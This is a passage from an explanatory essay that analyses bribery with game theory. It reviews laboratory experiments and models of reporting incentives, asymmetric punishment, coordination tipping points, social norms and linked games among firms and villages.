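Reporting often takes time and money. *Bribery Games on Interdependent Complex Networks* (Verma, Nandi and Sengupta, 2018) includes this cost in its model. A citizen with immunity gains by reporting only if the refund multiplied by the chance of a successful prosecution is greater than the cost of complaining. If 40% of complaints succeed, a citizen who paid a bribe of 150 rupees should spend no more than 60 on a complaint. For a bribe of 20 rupees, the limit is 8, which might not cover the bus fare. Small bribes could therefore survive even if the law worked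 well for large ones.

Dufwenberg and Spagnolo also modelled the proposal and found, according to Abbink and colleagues, that it works better when reporting is very cheap and officials are under pressure to perform. Without that pressure, an official who no longer dares to take bribes might stop processing applications. The laboratory game rules this out because an official who doesn't ask for a bribe always provides the service.

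Basu accepted that some people would still keep quiet. Agents who regularly pay bribes for their clients need officials to trust them, and one refund may not be worth losing that trust. Immunity could also encourage blackmail and false accusations, so he suggested heavier penalties for both.

### What students did in Hyderabad

Abbink and colleagues ran the game with 360 students in Hyderabad, using the words "bribe", "official" and "citizen". Each student played once. Citizens decided in advance how they would respond to every possible demand. They chose to pay and report in 25% of these decisions when both parties were liable, and in 59% when only the official was. The share in which they chose to pay without reporting fell from 58% to 19%.

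Citizens weren't thinking only of money. When both parties were liable, reporting always lowered a citizen's expected earnings, yet many reported large demands. When only the official was liable, reporting always raised expected earnings, but many tolerated small demands. The researchers suggest that citizens saw large demands as unfair and small ones as acceptable.

Two further versions tested Drèze's objections. In one, an official who escaped punishment after a report could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen. The other kept this option and removed the refund.

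| | Officials who demanded a bribe | Average demand (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both liable** | 17 of 45 | 152 |
| **Only the official liable** | 11 of 45 | 135 |
| **Official can retaliate** | 17 of 45 | 149 |
| **Official can retaliate, no refund** | 12 of 45 | 148 |

The evidence that immunity increases reporting is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces demands. The fall in the number of officials demanding bribes, from 17 to 11, was borderline significant in a simple comparison, though clearer once the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds. Officials may also have found it hard to predict how citizens would respond. Most officials asked for nothing whatever the law, so demands had limited room to fall.

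A self-interested official would never pay 50 rupees for revenge, so the option to retaliate shouldn't change the prediction of no bribes. But 44% of officials chose to retaliate when a refund was available. At that rate, reporting a demand of less than about 113 rupees would have lowered a citizen's expected earnings. Reporting fell when officials could retaliate. When they could retaliate and there was no refund, reporting was no longer significantly higher than when both parties were liable.

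The researchers conclude that refunds may not be necessary, because removing the refund had little further effect on reporting. But they removed it only in a game where officials could retaliate, and the possibility of retaliation had already made reporting less attractive. The refund might matter more to citizens who have no reason to fear retaliation.

Immunity did not appear to weaken citizens' scruples about paying. They refused in about 17% of their decisions when both parties were liable and 22% when only the official was, a difference that wasn't significant. This is some reassurance on Drèze's moral objection, but people's attitudes could still change after years under such a law. Citizens in the experiment also couldn't accuse an honest official, so the results don't show how serious a problem false accusations would be.

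### When the payer is guilty too

Basu didn't recommend full immunity for collusive bribes, because the payer has usually gained something undeserved. But he was still inclined to punish the official substantially more than the payer, to weaken the bond between them.

Leniency could have the opposite effect if the official can take the money and do nothing, because it can make the payer's threat to report credible, as Buccirossi and Spagnolo argued. Suppose a payer in the Bonn game has immunity and has sent 6 units for the favour worth 20, and that reporting recovers the money but cancels the favour. The payer would lose 14 by reporting if the official granted the favour, but would gain 6 if the official cheated. The official can therefore expect a report only after cheating. Cheating saves the official 6, so granting the favour is better if the expected penalty is more than 6.

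Engel, Goerg and Yu (2016), in *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Collusive Bribery*, tested this idea in Bonn and Shanghai. They note that Britain, France and the United States punish both parties equally, while China, Japan and Russia punish payers more lightly. According to the working paper, *Symmetric vs. Asymmetric Punishment Regimes for Bribery*, punishing payers more lightly than officials made payers in both cities more likely to report, but it also made officials more likely to grant the harmful favour.

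This is evidence against extending one-sided liability to collusive bribes. It also casts doubt on Spengler's advice to punish payers lightly, because clients in that model cannot report an official who cheats them.

An experiment in Thailand gives weak evidence in the other direction. ประเสริฐศรี (2011), in *The Role of Reward and Punishment in Solving the Problem of Ex-post Corruption*, studied people who have already broken the law, such as a driver who has run a red light. The offender owed a fine of 200 baht but could offer the official a bribe instead. Each of the 160 Thammasat University students played once, under one of five sets of rules, with 16 pairs per set. The instructions called the bribe a "transfer".

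An official who enforced the fine received a reward of 60 baht, and the penalty for offering a bribe was twice the amount offered. In the last version, the offender could also accuse the official, recover the bribe and escape the original fine. An accused official who had taken a bribe lost it, along with a wage of 100 baht.

| Rules | Offenders who offered a bribe | Officials willing to accept | Completed deals |
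|---|---|---|---|
| **No reward or penalty** | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| **Reward for enforcing the fine** | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| **Penalty for offering a bribe** | 14 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| **Reward and penalty** | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| **Reward, penalty and accusation** | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

ประเสริฐศรี argues that bribery is a cooperative game under the first four sets of rules, because both sides gain from a large enough bribe, and that allowing accusation turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still gain from a bribe followed by silence, but the offender does better by accusing the official, so the official refuses the bribe.

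The comparison is right about the lost cooperation but wrong about dominance, because the official's best choice depends on what the offender will do. Suppose the offender offers 100 baht. An official who accepts ends up with 200 if the offender stays silent and nothing if the offender makes an accusation, compared with 160 from enforcing the fine. This is a trust game like Ortmann's, except that here the official has to trust the payer.

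That trust would often have been misplaced. Accepting 100 baht is worthwhile only if the offender is more than 80% likely to stay silent, but six of the 12 offenders who offered a bribe also chose to accuse the official. Even so, seven of the 16 officials were willing to accept. ประเสริฐศรี suggests that accusations weren't more common because offenders valued returning a favour above exposing wrongdoing.

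None of the differences in offers or acceptances between the rules was statistically significant, and the fall from nine completed deals to six could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, the order of events may explain why accusation reduced bribery in Thailand while leniency increased favours in Bonn and Shanghai. A Thai official who took the bribe let the offender off immediately, so the offender didn't need a threat to make the official deliver. Making an accusation also cancelled the offender's original fine, so the offender didn't lose the favour by accusing the official.

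## Do people bribe because they expect others to?

Fines and reporting rules discourage bribery by making it less profitable. They may matter less if people bribe mainly because they expect everyone else to. Bribery is then one equilibrium of a coordination game, rather than a dominant strategy as it is for the two firms in the fixed-price game. In a coordination game, people do best by acting as most others do, whether that means bribing or staying honest.

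Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2015), in *Who Doesn't?*, give the example of a driver who has broken a traffic rule. If police officers commonly take bribes, a banknote slipped into the driving licence will probably save the driver a hefty fine. If they hardly ever do, the bribe could get the driver into worse trouble than the original offence.

### A tipping point

Suppose every official in a large civil service can take a bribe worth 8, and the fine for taking it is 40. Investigators can look into only a limited number of cases, so a corrupt official's chance of being caught falls steadily as more colleagues take bribes, from 50% if none of them do to 10% if all of them do.

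| Colleagues who take bribes | Expected fine | Net gain from taking the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20 | −12 |
| **50%** | 12 | −4 |
| **75%** | 8 | 0 |
| **All** | 4 | 4 |

An official does better to take bribes if they expect more than 75% of their colleagues to do so, and to stay honest if they expect fewer. This makes 75% a tipping point, and both a completely honest civil service and a completely corrupt one are Nash equilibria. If 70% of officials take bribes, those who do are losing money on average and have a reason to stop. Each one who stops makes bribery riskier for the rest, so corruption should shrink until it disappears. If 80% take bribes, the honest officials would do better to take them too, and corruption should spread to everyone.

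In a second civil service, the chance of getting caught is 10% whatever anyone else does. The expected fine is always 4, so taking a bribe always leaves an official 4 better off and is a dominant strategy. If universal corruption also leaves each official 10 worse off through worse roads, schools and hospitals, a fully corrupt civil service looks the same in both cases. Every official takes bribes, and every official would be better off if nobody did.

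Tripling the fine to 120 would end bribery in both games, because even a 10% chance of getting caught would then mean an expected fine of 12, more than the bribe is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma, officials would go back to taking bribes as soon as the fine returned to 40. In the coordination game, a temporary increase could have a permanent effect. Officials would stay honest after the fine returned to 40 because their colleagues would also be honest, so anyone who took a bribe would have a 50% chance of getting caught and an expected fine of 20.

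A change in expectations might even be enough by itself. If every official came to believe that half of the others were about to become honest, each would do better by becoming honest too, so more would become honest than they had expected. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same belief would change nothing, because an official still gains 4 from a bribe when everyone else is honest.

Such a belief may be hard to create, though. A minister can announce that corruption is over, but even an official who is impressed by the speech will still take bribes if colleagues seem likely to ignore it. The speech's effect depends on whether officials think that other officials believe the minister.

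The example assumes that corruption overwhelms the investigators, but bribery might also be more attractive when it is common for other reasons. In *Endogenous Corruption in Economic Development*, Blackburn, Bose and Haque (2004) mention two from earlier work: the penalty may be lighter, and people may feel less stigma. Their own model adds a financial reason. Tax collectors take bribes to hide households' income, so when more collectors are corrupt, the government must set higher taxes to balance its budget. Households will then pay larger bribes to avoid those taxes, which makes corruption more attractive to other collectors.

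In that model, poor economies have a single equilibrium with a lot of corruption, and rich ones have a single equilibrium with little. Economies in between can end up in either state. Blackburn and colleagues point out that corruption ratings vary more among middle-income countries than among rich or poor ones. Their theory predicts this, but middle-income countries also differ from each other in many other ways, so it is fairly weak evidence for a coordination game.

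### How a few honest people can tip the balance

Bribery can be a prisoner's dilemma in each encounter and a coordination game overall. *Evolution and Revolution* (Bicchieri and Rovelli, 1995) models a fixed population whose members meet randomly chosen opponents and play a series of prisoner's dilemmas with each one. Some players adapt their behaviour to what they experience. Others never adapt, including a small group who are always conditionally honest. Bicchieri and Rovelli worked out when a corrupt equilibrium exists and when it is stable.

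The payoffs from the prisoners' story show why a small group could matter. In each round, two honest players get 2 each, two corrupt players get 1 each, and a corrupt player who meets an honest one gets 3 while the honest player gets 0. Each pair plays ten rounds on average, and neither player knows which round will be the last. A conditionally honest player starts honestly and then copies the partner's previous move. The table gives the average total for the player named on the left.

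| | Partner is conditionally honest | Partner is always corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditionally honest** | 20 | 9 |
| **Always corrupt** | 12 | 10 |

Corruption is dominant in any single round, but over a whole relationship, the better of these two strategies depends on the partner. Conditional honesty earns 1 point less than corruption against a corrupt partner and 8 points more with a conditionally honest one, so it is the better choice if more than one person in nine (about 11%) is conditionally honest.

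If only 5% of players are committed to honesty, corruption scores higher and the adaptive players stay corrupt. But if corruption gradually damages the economy until two corrupt partners get only half a point each per round, the share needed to make honesty the better strategy falls to just under 4%, so 5% is enough. Adaptive players begin to switch, and each switch makes honesty more rewarding for the others. A corrupt system could therefore look stable for decades and then collapse quickly, even if the number of committed honest people never changed.

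### Is systemic corruption a collective action problem?

Economists usually treat official corruption as a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as the government, delegates work to an agent, such as a tax inspector, who may abuse the position when nobody is watching. The usual remedies are closer monitoring and heavier penalties.

Persson, Rothstein and Teorell argue in *Why Anticorruption Reform Fails* that reforms fail in thoroughly corrupt countries because they assume an honest principal who wants to enforce them. If the people at the top are corrupt too, any reform that depends on them will break down. Persson and colleagues think corruption in these countries is closer to a collective action problem, in which people would all gain by acting together but each has a reason not to.

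Their earlier working paper, *The Failure of Anti-Corruption Policies* (2010), applied this argument to Africa. Most people may condemn corruption and know how much damage it does, but in the short term they lose more than they gain by fighting it, so few keep doing so. Widespread bribery therefore doesn't show that people approve of it.

The term "collective action problem" covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game, so the argument is less precise than it sounds. Suppose a hundred villagers know that their land registrar takes bribes. A villager who complains alone risks losing a plot of land, but the registrar can't punish a hundred people at once. If each villager would complain once enough others did, they are in a coordination game and a public meeting might solve the problem. But some may prefer to stay at home and let other people's complaints get the registrar replaced.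 If everyone prefers that, the villagers are in a prisoner's dilemma and the meeting will achieve little.

Marquette and Peiffer, who criticize the collective-action view, summarize it as the claim that people gain little from refusing to take part in corruption if they can't trust others to refuse too. That sounds like a coordination game. The argument about what people lose by fighting corruption fits either a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma.

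Devpolicy's *Corruption and collective action* (2015) sets out the critics' three main objections. One is that researchers have borrowed too little from the theory of collective action. They have concentrated on what people believe about others in their group, but the theory also covers many other influences on whether groups cooperate.

Another is that the principal–agent and collective-action approaches complement each other. The civil service example supports this, because tripling the fine is an ordinary principal–agent remedy, yet it moves officials from one equilibrium of a coordination game to the other. Persson and colleagues reply to their critics that such tools won't solve systemic corruption, and that elites are the people least likely to carry out reforms. This is an objection to relying on the fine, since a minister who profits from bribery won't want to triple it, but it doesn't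 show that the fine would fail if someone imposed it.

Corruption persists partly because it solves problems for the people who take part in it. The critics' last objection, which they consider the most important, is that both approaches overlook this. For example, a family may pay a bribe because it is the only way to get a sick child into hospital, and learning that other families have stopped paying would not change that.

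If this objection is right, the coordination game can become a prisoner's dilemma again. In the civil service example, the expected fine is never more than 20. If the bribe were worth 25 to an official with no other way to feed a family, taking it would be dominant, and changing expectations wouldn't help. Persson and colleagues reply that corruption may solve individuals' problems in the short term but is still a problem for society. That is true of any prisoner's dilemma, and people would still need another way to solve their individual problems.

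### Inviting the minister to Paris

A descriptive norm is a belief about how common a behaviour is, not whether people approve of it. Köbis and colleagues focused on descriptive norms because people in very corrupt countries also tend to think corruption is wrong, so differences in disapproval can't easily explain why some places have so much more of it. They also thought descriptive norms would be easier to change.

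Each participant played the chief executive of a construction company competing with one other company for a bridge contract. In each round, both companies had a budget of 50 and could bid any multiple of 10. The higher bidder won a contract worth 120, or the companies split it if their bids were equal, and each company kept whatever it hadn't bid. Only the participant's company could invite the minister in charge to an event before the bidding, at its own expense, in return for favourable treatment if the bids were equal.

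In the payoff table published by Köbis and colleagues, a company's best bid is 10 more than its rival's, up to the limit of 50. If the rival bids 30, for example, the company earns 130 by bidding 40 and only 120 by bidding 50. Bidding 50 is therefore not a dominant strategy, although they describe it as one. Two bids of 50 are a Nash equilibrium, in which each company gets 60, unless a participant has won over the minister and gets 120.

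In the first study, 66 students in Amsterdam said beforehand how common they thought it was for companies to take officials on private holidays in return for business advantages. They could then invite the minister to a banquet, which won them half of any tied rounds, and those who did could add a private holiday, which won them all the ties. Forty-two students chose the banquet, and 22 of them added the holiday. Students who thought such holidays were more common were more likely to offer either favour. Their beliefs about other kinds of misconduct at work, such as copying company software, didn't predict what they did.

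A second study, with 119 students, found a stronger link. This time the researchers asked about beliefs after the game, so students who had bribed the minister may have tried to excuse themselves by saying that many others would do the same.

The third study, run online with 259 people in the United States, tested whether beliefs cause bribery. Just before the decision, some read that "Almost nobody invites the Minister", some read that almost everybody does, and the rest read neither. The first message cut the odds of bribing by a factor of 2.3 compared with no message, which would reduce a bribery rate of 70% to about 50%.

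The message that almost everybody bribes had no effect on behaviour, although it made participants think bribery was more common. Köbis and colleagues point out that people who read no message already thought bribery was quite common. A tipping point would produce the same result, because people who already expect enough bribery to join in have no reason to change when they learn there is more.

But the payoffs in this game had no tipping point. The rival company couldn't bribe and nobody could get caught, so an invitation was worth the same however many other people invited the minister. Participants who changed their minds must have had some other reason. Bribery may feel less wrong when everyone does it. Some participants may also have read "almost nobody" as a hint that the researchers disapproved.

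Refusing to bribe the minister also cost participants nothing, because they received course credit or a small fixed payment whatever they decided. The experiment is good evidence that a single sentence can change what people do in an imaginary dilemma, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a company from bribing if the company expected to lose a contract otherwise.

In *Norm, gender, and bribe-giving*, Lan and Hong (2017) ran a bribery game in Beijing with real money. Players competed at creative tasks, such as inventing metaphors, for a prize of 150 tokens per round, and could send the referee up to 90 tokens. The referee kept only the winner's bribe. After two rounds, the researchers showed players an invented figure for the average bribe their rivals were paying, which was 15 tokens for some players and 85 for others. Players moved their bribes towards the figure they saw while trying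 to stay slightly above it.

Lan and Hong interpret this partly as conformity. But a player who does not care about fitting in might do the same, because the best offer is a little more than the rival's, as it was for the firms bidding for a contract.

### When everyone pays for too much corruption

In the civil service example, each corrupt official makes bribery safer for the others. *The Tragedy of Corruption* (Chen, Jiang and Villeval, 2015) studies the opposite case, in which bribery becomes dangerous for everyone once too many officials take part, for example because there is a mass crackdown or the government loses the public's confidence.

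At Zhejiang University in China, 360 students played a version of the 30-round Bonn game. When a firm got permission for its project, every other firm lost 2 units. If more than 60% of the officials in a group accepted a bribe in the same round, every official, honest or not, risked losing 80% of that round's earnings. The chance of this loss was 20% in some groups and 60% in others.

Suppose the risk is 60% and a firm has sent 5 units, which are worth 15 to the official. The table gives the official's average earnings in that round, before subtracting the small cost of granting permission.

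| Other officials | Official refuses | Official accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Too few accept to create a risk** | 36 | 51 |
| **One more acceptance would create it** | 36 | 26.5 |
| **Enough accept to create it already** | 18.7 | 26.5 |

Accepting is the better choice unless the official's own decision would take the group over the limit, so the game is very close to a prisoner's dilemma but not quite one. Officials didn't know whether their decision would do this, because nobody told them how many others had accepted. If the risk were 20%, accepting would be dominant, because an official would earn 42.8 even when taking the group over the limit, compared with 36 from refusing.

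Firms offered bribes in 72% of rounds, and officials accepted 81% of the offers. With the higher risk, the share of officials who both took a bribe and granted permission fell only from 47% to 39% in groups of 20 people, and from 40% to 31% in groups of ten. Corruption increased over time in every version except small groups with the higher risk, where each official's decision was more likely to matter.

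Officials were more likely to accept bribes if they thought corruption was common in their group, and slightly more likely to accept one in the round after a collective punishment. Chen and colleagues suggest that the officials were trying to recover their losses after the punishment, or that they had learned from it how many of their colleagues were corrupt. The second explanation fits the table, since refusing a bribe achieves nothing if the group is already over the limit.

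The researchers conclude that corruption left both sides worse off, because firms earned an average of 34.6 units per round and officials earned 34.2, when each could have earned 36 without bribery. But these averages combine four quite different versions of the game.

| Version | Firms' average | Officials' average |
|---|---|---|
| **20 people, 20% risk** | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| **20 people, 60% risk** | 33.3 | 30.6 |
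| **10 people, 20% risk** | 37.8 | 37.5 |
| **10 people, 60% risk** | 37.0 | 31.5 |

Both sides lost only in large groups with the higher risk of punishment. In small groups with the lower risk, both did better than if they had stayed honest. So even when almost everyone behaves corruptly, whether bribery leaves the people involved worse off depends on how much they harm each other and how likely they are to be punished.

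### Following the crowd when it doesn't pay

In the experiment where a bribe raised the chance of an accident, Ahloy and colleagues also asked participants what they expected others to do. Each group had one official and three citizens. Before deciding, each citizen estimated how many of the other two would offer a bribe, and could earn money for an accurate estimate.

A successful briber received a service worth 12 units, which raised their own expected losses by 7 or 8 units, almost regardless of what the others did. A bribe of less than 4 units was therefore profitable if the official accepted it, however many others paid. But the group's expected total earnings fell from about 190 units if nobody bribed to 181 if all three citizens did. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which citizens' expectations about each other shouldn't have mattered.

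Participants' expectations seemed to matter a lot. For each additional citizen they expected to offer a bribe, participants were 12.6 percentage points more likely to offer one themselves. This figure comes from comparing the same people at different points in the experiment, so it can't be due to corrupt people generally having a low opinion of others. But participants' own plans may have shaped their expectations, since someone who has decided to bribe this time may assume that others have decided the same.

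Ahloy and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not try to change them, so the experiment can't show whether the beliefs led people to bribe or bribing shaped the beliefs. Participants also weren't calculating very carefully. In most parts of the experiment, the median bribe was more than 4 units, so the typical briber could expect to lose money.

A second experiment, with 144 people, described the bribe as a way to skip a driving test. A third of the drivers were naturally good and could skip it without endangering anyone. Those who knew they were good drivers were 36 percentage points more likely to offer a bribe than those who knew they weren't, but they also had more to gain. When drivers had to guess which type they were, they were 7.7 percentage points more likely to bribe for each additional person they expected to do so. Their guesses about their own ability made no clear difference.

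### National stereotypes

A person who offers a bribe also has to guess whether the official will take it. In *Conditional bribery*, Dorrough and colleagues (2023) studied these guesses with 5,582 people in 18 countries. Participants first played a citizen seeking a licence. For each of the 18 countries, including their own, they decided whether to bribe an official from that country or obtain the licence officially. They then played the official and decided whether to accept bribes from citizens of each country.

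The stakes were small. According to the supplement to the preprint *Bribery across nations*, a completed bribe earned the citizen an extra €0.75 and the official an extra €0.50, and reduced a donation to a climate charity. Participants could also earn money by correctly guessing how often people from each country offered and accepted bribes.

Participants offered more bribes to officials from countries with a reputation for corruption. Indian officials were almost twice as likely to receive an offer as Canadian ones, according to the Max Planck Society's *Biases about bribery in certain countries facilitate corruption*. The partner's nationality influenced decisions more than the participant's own, which is hard to explain if people bribe simply because of the culture they come from.

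Participants largely agreed about which countries were corrupt, but were wrong about how their partners would behave. On average they expected 42% of Americans and 47% of Russians to accept a bribe, but 56% of Americans and 33% of Russians did. Across all 18 countries, the higher the expected acceptance rate, the lower the actual rate tended to be.

The experiment shows that people act on their expectations even when those expectations are badly mistaken. It doesn't show that Russian officials are more honest than American ones. The "officials" were ordinary members of an online survey panel, so a stereotype that was wrong about them could still be accurate for the people who issue licences in Moscow.

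Bernd Irlenbusch, one of the researchers, suggests that overcoming such biases could help fight corruption. But correct information reduces bribery only where people have overestimated how corrupt others are. It might lead people to offer Russians fewer bribes, but anyone who learned that Americans accept bribes more often than expected would have a reason to bribe them more often.

Siol, Dorrough and colleagues (2026), in *Country Perceptions Shape Transnational Bribery and its Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 4,081 people in 20 countries and added a risk of detection. If a bribe was detected, both players lost all their earnings. People offered more bribes to officials from countries where they expected acceptance, and fewer where they expected detection. About 83% changed their decision according to the official's country, and 15% never offered a bribe. Only 1% behaved as if offering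 a bribe was the best choice whoever the official was, by offering one to officials from all 20 countries.

Siol and colleagues also compared these decisions with 16 years of news reports and social media posts. Participants offered more bribes to countries that the media portrayed as corrupt. Coverage over many years predicted their decisions more reliably than coverage from the previous month or six months. The researchers can't tell whether the coverage caused the expectations. If it did, a government that cleaned up its civil service might have to wait years before foreigners stopped offering bribes.

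## What does a two-player game leave out?

The main objection to two-player models of bribery is that their payoffs leave out how relatives, neighbours and business contacts treat someone after a bribe, which can matter more than the bribe itself. Participants who judged officials by nationality had little else to go on, since they would never meet them. Real payers and officials may be cousins, neighbours or old customers, and rival firms often buy from each other or belong to the same trade association.

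*On culture and corruption* (2017) gives an example from India, where people often criticize a senior official who fails to find a government job for a close relative or someone from the same village. The same people may also condemn corruption in general. A model that gives this official a payoff of zero for refusing to help leaves out the criticism that would follow.

Outside ties can also change the competition between firms. Suppose the two firms competing for a contract worth 100, with a bribe of 20, also supply each other with parts, and this trade is worth 35 to each. If only one firm bribes, the honest one ends the trade, but if both bribe, they keep trading.

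| | B stays honest | B bribes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | 85, 85 | 0, 80 |
| **A bribes** | 80, 0 | 65, 65 |

Firm A now does better by staying honest if B is honest (85 instead of 80) and by bribing if B bribes (65 instead of 0). Bribing was dominant when the firms competed only for the contract, but adding the trade makes this a coordination game.

In this example, though, ending the trade would also cost the honest firm 35, so its rival might not believe the threat. A convincing model has to explain why people would actually cut off someone they profit from.

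### A pact between rivals

In Kingston's one-shot model, competition for an official's favour leaves every client with an expected gain of zero. Kingston also considers a repeated version, in which the same clients could agree not to bribe, on the understanding that if anyone breaks the agreement, everyone returns to bribing permanently. While the agreement holds, the official has no reason to announce a corrupt rule, because it would bring in no bribes and might lead to a fine.

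A client who breaks the pact needs only a token bribe, since nobody else is paying. Suppose the favour is worth *R* and the client would win it with probability γ under the impartial rule. Breaking the pact gains the client (1 − γ)*R* now, but loses γ*R* in every later contest. If there is a contest in each later period with probability *p*, and the discount factor is δ, the client keeps to the pact only if

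1 − γ ≤ δ*p*γ/(1 − δ).

Suppose two clients have equal chances of winning a favour worth 100, the discount factor is 0.8, and a contest occurs in one period out of five. An honest client expects 50 from today's contest. Later contests are worth 10 per period on average, which adds up to 40 after discounting. Honesty is therefore worth 90, less than the 100 from bribing, so the pact fails. It would hold if contests occurred in at least one period out of four.

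The condition is hardest to meet for the client with the smallest chance of winning honestly, who has the most to gain from a bribe and the least to lose. With a discount factor of 0.8, a client whose chance is below 20% will break the pact even if there is a contest in every period, so repetition alone can't sustain a pact among six equal clients, who each have a one-in-six chance.

### Putting trade at stake

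Kingston then supposes that the clients also trade with each other. This creates linked games, which are separate games among the same people where conduct in one is rewarded or punished in another. The trade is itself a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, a client can provide a service that costs 5 and is worth 9 to the partner. If both do so, each gains 4. A client who accepts the service without returning it gains 9, which is 5 more than from cooperating, but the partner then stops trading and the cheat loses 4 in every later period.

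This makes the threat to stop trading with a briber credible. Once the partners no longer trust each other, each expects nothing in return for a service, so neither has an interest in providing one.

If the two clients would stop trading over a bribe, a client who plans to bribe might as well cheat in the trade at the same time. The table shows the total payoff from each course.

| | Stay honest | Bribe and cheat |
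|---|---|---|
| **Today's contest** | 50 | 100 |
| **Later contests** | 40 | 0 |
| **Trade, now and later** | 20 | 9 |
| **Total** | 110 | 109 |

Without the trade, breaking the pact is worth 10 more than keeping it. On its own, honest trade is worth 11 more than cheating, because it gives up 5 today but preserves future gains of 16. That surplus is just enough to offset the 10, so the pact holds when the trade is added.

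With *N* clients who all trade with each other, the general condition for honesty is

(*N* − 1)[δ*z*/(1 − δ) − *u*] ≥ *R*[1 − γ − δ*p*γ/(1 − δ)],

where *u* is the gain from cheating one partner and *z* is the value of each later period of trade with that partner. Kingston multiplies the left side by *N*, although a client has only *N* − 1 partners. With *N*, the totals in the example would be 130 for honesty and 118 for bribery. The slip matters more for larger favours, since with *N* the pact appears to survive favours worth up to 220, when the real limit is 110.

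Adding clients gives each one more trade to lose but a smaller chance of winning honestly, so it can strengthen or weaken the pact. With the numbers above and equal chances, the pact holds for two clients, fails for three to eight, and holds again for nine or more. Trade can deter bribery even by a client with no honest chance of winning, which repeated contests can never do. With ten trading partners, that client would get 200 from honest trade and 190 from bribing and cheating everyone.

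But linking the games can backfire. If the favour is worth 200, the client in the table gets 209 from bribing and cheating but only 200 from honesty. The threat then no longer prevents the bribe, and carrying out the threat ends a trade that would have survived if the clients had kept the two games separate.

Neither bribery nor honesty is a dominant strategy in the linked game. A client who expects a boycott does better to stay honest, but if nobody punishes bribery, the clients can go on trading and bribing indefinitely, even when a pact would make them all better off.

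### Trade associations and villages

Kingston cites a study of clothing manufacturers in Turkey whose trade association gave members real benefits, so a member considering a private deal with officials had to weigh the risk of losing membership. In Bangladesh, associations were too weak to stop individual firms from seeking exemptions, some so specific that an informed observer could tell which firm had asked. In the model, an association can deter bribery only if membership is valuable, it can expel members, bribes tend to be discovered, and most of the competing firms belong. These conditions may help explain why the associations differed.

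The anthropologist T. Scarlett Epstein made a closer comparison between two villages in southern India, which had similar economies, sizes and mixes of castes until a canal brought irrigation to one of them in 1939. Farmers there began to grow sugar cane, which needs a lot of labour, so the villagers came to depend on each other more. They refused to compete with one another for the government's favour and presented a united front to officials.

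The other village lay above the level of the water. Many of its residents bought fields or found jobs elsewhere and had fewer dealings with their neighbours. They used bribes, personal contacts and caste loyalty to get officials and police on their side in local disputes, mostly about land.

The height of the canal had nothing to do with how honest the villagers were, so this is better evidence than most comparisons between communities. But it covers only two villages, and irrigation changed more than the ties between neighbours. Sugar cane was more profitable than the old crops, and people with more money may have needed officials' help less.

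Kingston tentatively extends the argument to countries. Britain reduced corruption in the nineteenth century, before the state grew to its modern size. India introduced extensive controls on trade, credit and land after independence, when its business associations were weak. These controls made officials' favours more valuable. By the time stronger ties made an honest equilibrium possible, people had learned to expect bribery. Kingston adds that half-hearted crackdowns could make this worse, because each one that fails gives people more reason to doubt the next.

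In *How Business Community Institutions Can Help Fight Corruption*, Dixit (2014) proposes creating such a pact deliberately. A business association would investigate bribery, and its members would refuse to supply, lend to or work with any firm it convicted. Members would have a selfish reason to join the boycott, since a firm that has already lost its reputation has less to lose by cheating them.

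In Dixit's example, the association convicts 25% of bribers and 1% of innocent firms, and a conviction destroys 90% of the value of the firm's licence and its future business. The fine needed to deter officials from taking bribes is about 48% of the licence's value without the association and less than 10% with it. Both figures assume very effective policing, in which an official who demands half the value of a licence always gets caught. With a weaker association, officials ask for smaller bribes, but they have to give bribers better odds of winning to make the risk worthwhile.

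Dixit thinks even a 25% success rate would be worth having. But an association that can shut a firm out of business could also use that power against honest newcomers, so he wants outsiders and new firms on its tribunal.

### Do people link their games?

Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, tested whether linking two games helps people cooperate. In Lausanne, 436 students each played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas side by side, either with the same partner in both or with a different partner in each. Mutual cooperation paid 135 points in each game and mutual defection paid 60. Cheating a cooperative partner paid 144 in one game and 216 in the other, which made cooperation harder to sustain in the game that paid 216.

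After three rounds, the chance of another round was 10%, 50% or 90%. At 50%, theory predicts that players can cooperate in the harder game only if they have the same partner in both games, because each can then punish cheating in one game by defecting in both. But having the same partner made no significant difference to cooperation in either game at any probability tested.

The students did link the games. At 50%, students who had cooperated in both games and been cheated in one retaliated in both 25% of the time if they had a single partner, compared with 15% if they had two. Those with a single partner were also more likely to forgive the cheating and cooperate in both games (30% against 17%). Linking helped some pairs to cooperate fully and led others to defect in both games. A second experiment with 128 people, who learned the result of the harder game before playing the easier one,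 again found linking but no overall increase in cooperation.

This is a problem for Kingston's argument, because it suggests that people who threaten to end a trade may often lose it without preventing the bribe. The experiment didn't involve bribery, though, and each student had at most two partners at a time, so it couldn't test a boycott by a whole community.

A pact also requires every client to trust the others. According to *Coordination and Cooperation*, many experiments have found that some people consistently try to cooperate in repeated games and others do not, even when cooperation is an equilibrium. The same working paper reports that people who take the risky option in a stag hunt are more likely to try to cooperate.

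### When close ties help corruption

Kingston (2007), in *Parochial corruption*, argues that ties between a payer and an official can help people enforce corrupt deals and favour their kin.

In the Bonn game, an official who takes the money and withholds the favour saves 6 units. But if the payer is the official's cousin, and the family trouble from cheating a cousin would be as bad for the official as losing 10 units, the official does better to grant the favour. The cousin can then safely send the money, and each of them earns 48 units instead of 36.

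*Unpacking bribery* treats a bribe as an exchange of favours in which one side repays the other with money. On this view, bribery depends on the same social ties that make people return ordinary favours. Well-connected people may not need to pay, since an official who helps a cousin can expect help later. That official would count as honest in a game that tracks only payments.

Whether ties encourage or prevent corruption therefore depends on whom they connect. Kingston contrasts societies where people have strong ties within separate groups with societies where ties cross groups. Strong ties within a caste can give its members an advantage with an official from the same caste, but they can't enforce a pact with rivals from another. The second Indian village seems to have had this problem, since its residents relied on caste loyalty to win officials over.

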